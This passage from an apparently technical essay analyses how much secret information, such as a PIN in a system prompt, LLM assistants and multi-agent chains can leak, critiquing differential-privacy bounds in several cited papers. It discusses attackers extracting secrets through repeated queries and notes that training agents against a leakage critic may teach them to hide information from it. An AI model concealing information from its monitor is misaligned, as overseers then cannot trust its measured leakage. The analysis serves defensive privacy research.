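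The guarantee must cover the whole secret. If it covers only pairs of PINs that differ in a single digit, the probability of a conversation may differ by a factor of up to e^(4ε) between two PINs that differ in all four digits. The second bound on mutual information then grows by a factor of 16, or by a factor of 4 if the digits are independent.

Many systems satisfy only approximate differential privacy, which allows the condition to fail by a small probability δ. Mutual information then has no useful general limit. A model that reveals its whole secret with probability δ and otherwise gives a fixed refusal meets the condition even with ε = 0, yet leaks δ × H(S) bits. With a document of 50,000 bits and δ = 0.001, it leaks 50 bits. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) shows that the problem remains even when δ is exponentially small. Bounds are possible for restricted priors, such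 as the uniformly random bits that *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) considers. Another option is KL-DP, a definition in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) that limits divergence directly. If the divergence between the output distributions for any two secrets is at most ε nats, so is the mutual information.

*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) applies approximate differential privacy to a model that paraphrases documents containing personal data. For each token, the method runs the model with and without the sensitive words and mixes the two distributions, keeping the mixture close to the distribution without them. In tests, an attacker tried to pick the right details from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The attack that was strongest against most methods succeeded 26% to 29% of the time against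 DP-Fusion, compared with 63% when the model paraphrased the original document and 28% when it was given only a redacted one.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Thareja and colleagues report an ε of 16 to 66 for the whole text. Since e¹⁶ is about 9 million, even a guarantee at the low end of that range could not rule out that the text reveals a PIN. The guarantee also covers only the words that someone has marked as sensitive.

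A small ε suits secrets that should not affect the answers. If the assistant is supposed to confirm whether a PIN is correct, it has to be far more likely to say "yes" when the secret PIN matches the user's guess than when it doesn't, which a small ε does not allow.

### Private training does not protect the prompt

Developers can also apply differential privacy during training, which limits how much any one training record affects the model's parameters. This does not protect a PIN that a company later puts in the system prompt, because the PIN was not in the training data. The model could print the PIN in full without violating the differential privacy guarantee. Balashov and colleagues concede in their comparison of defences that private training does not stop leaks of retrieved documents, which also enter through the prompt.

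They nevertheless claim to derive a bound under which an attacker on an ε-private model needs "exponentially more queries (in ε)". Taken literally, this is backwards, since a larger ε means weaker privacy. Their own analysis only supports a limit of about ε nats per answer, so an attacker needs at least H(S)/ε answers. The tighter bound raises this to 2H(S)/ε². For a random PIN, which has 9.21 nats of entropy, the minimums are:

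| ε per answer | Answers needed, from the ε bound | Answers needed, from the ε²/2 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 93 | 1,843 |
| 0.01 | 922 | 184,207 |

Making ε ten times smaller raises the minimum tenfold under the first bound and a hundredfold under the second, so neither bound grows exponentially as ε shrinks.

When the secret is in the training data, more queries cannot raise the leakage above the original limit, because the differential privacy guarantee covers the trained parameters and every later answer is calculated from them. Balashov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with ε = 3 per document. If that guarantee holds exactly, with δ = 0, and the secret appears in only one document, all the model's answers together leak at most 3 nats (4.3 bits) about it, so no number of queries could extract a random PIN with certainty.

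### Several agents in a row

Some systems pass a request through several agents, each with its own confidential information. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ask how much the final output then reveals. Agent i receives the previous agent's output, some public input and its own secret Sᵢ, and produces an output Oᵢ. The adversary sees only the last output, O_N. They assume that the secrets are independent of each other and that earlier secrets can affect later outputs only through the messages the agents pass on. If each agent's output leaks at most εᵢ about its own secret, they prove that

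I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σᵢ 2^(N−i) εᵢ

Here εᵢ is a limit on mutual information, not a differential-privacy parameter. If five agents each leak at most 0.1 bits, the bound is 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri interpret the powers of two to mean that leaks are amplified and that the earliest agents' leaks matter most.

The powers of two come from the proof, and a different order of steps removes them. Start the chain rule with the last agent:

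I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁, …, S_{N−1} | S_N)

The first term is at most ε_N. Earlier secrets reach O_N only through O_{N−1}, and S_N is independent of both those secrets and O_{N−1}, so the second term is at most I(O_{N−1}; S₁, …, S_{N−1}). That is the original problem with one agent fewer. Repeating the step gives

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ

For the five agents, the limit is 0.5 bits instead of 3.1, and an early leak counts no more than a late one.

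The restriction to the final output matters more than the powers of two. If two agents split the earlier XOR pair, so that the first sends the random bit R and the second outputs S₂ XOR R, both bounds are zero. But an adversary who also reads the message between the agents learns S₂ exactly.

Asif and Amiri also trained agents with a penalty on estimated leakage. For one 7-billion-parameter model answering medical questions, average estimated leakage per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. The penalty reduced these figures to 0.06 and 0.14. With two agents, it also reduced the share of harmless questions answered correctly from 95% to 89%. The experiment did not measure the leakage of the final output, which the theorem bounds given each agent's leakage, so the rise from two to five agents does not confirm the amplification.

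The penalty also doesn't guarantee a limit. It relies on MINE, whose estimates can be too low, and training may teach the agents to hide information from the critic without removing it. The theorem covers only one request. An adversary who sends many requests about the same secrets may learn more from a later one, as in the example of the 16 folders. Each εᵢ would therefore have to hold for whatever the adversary has already learned.
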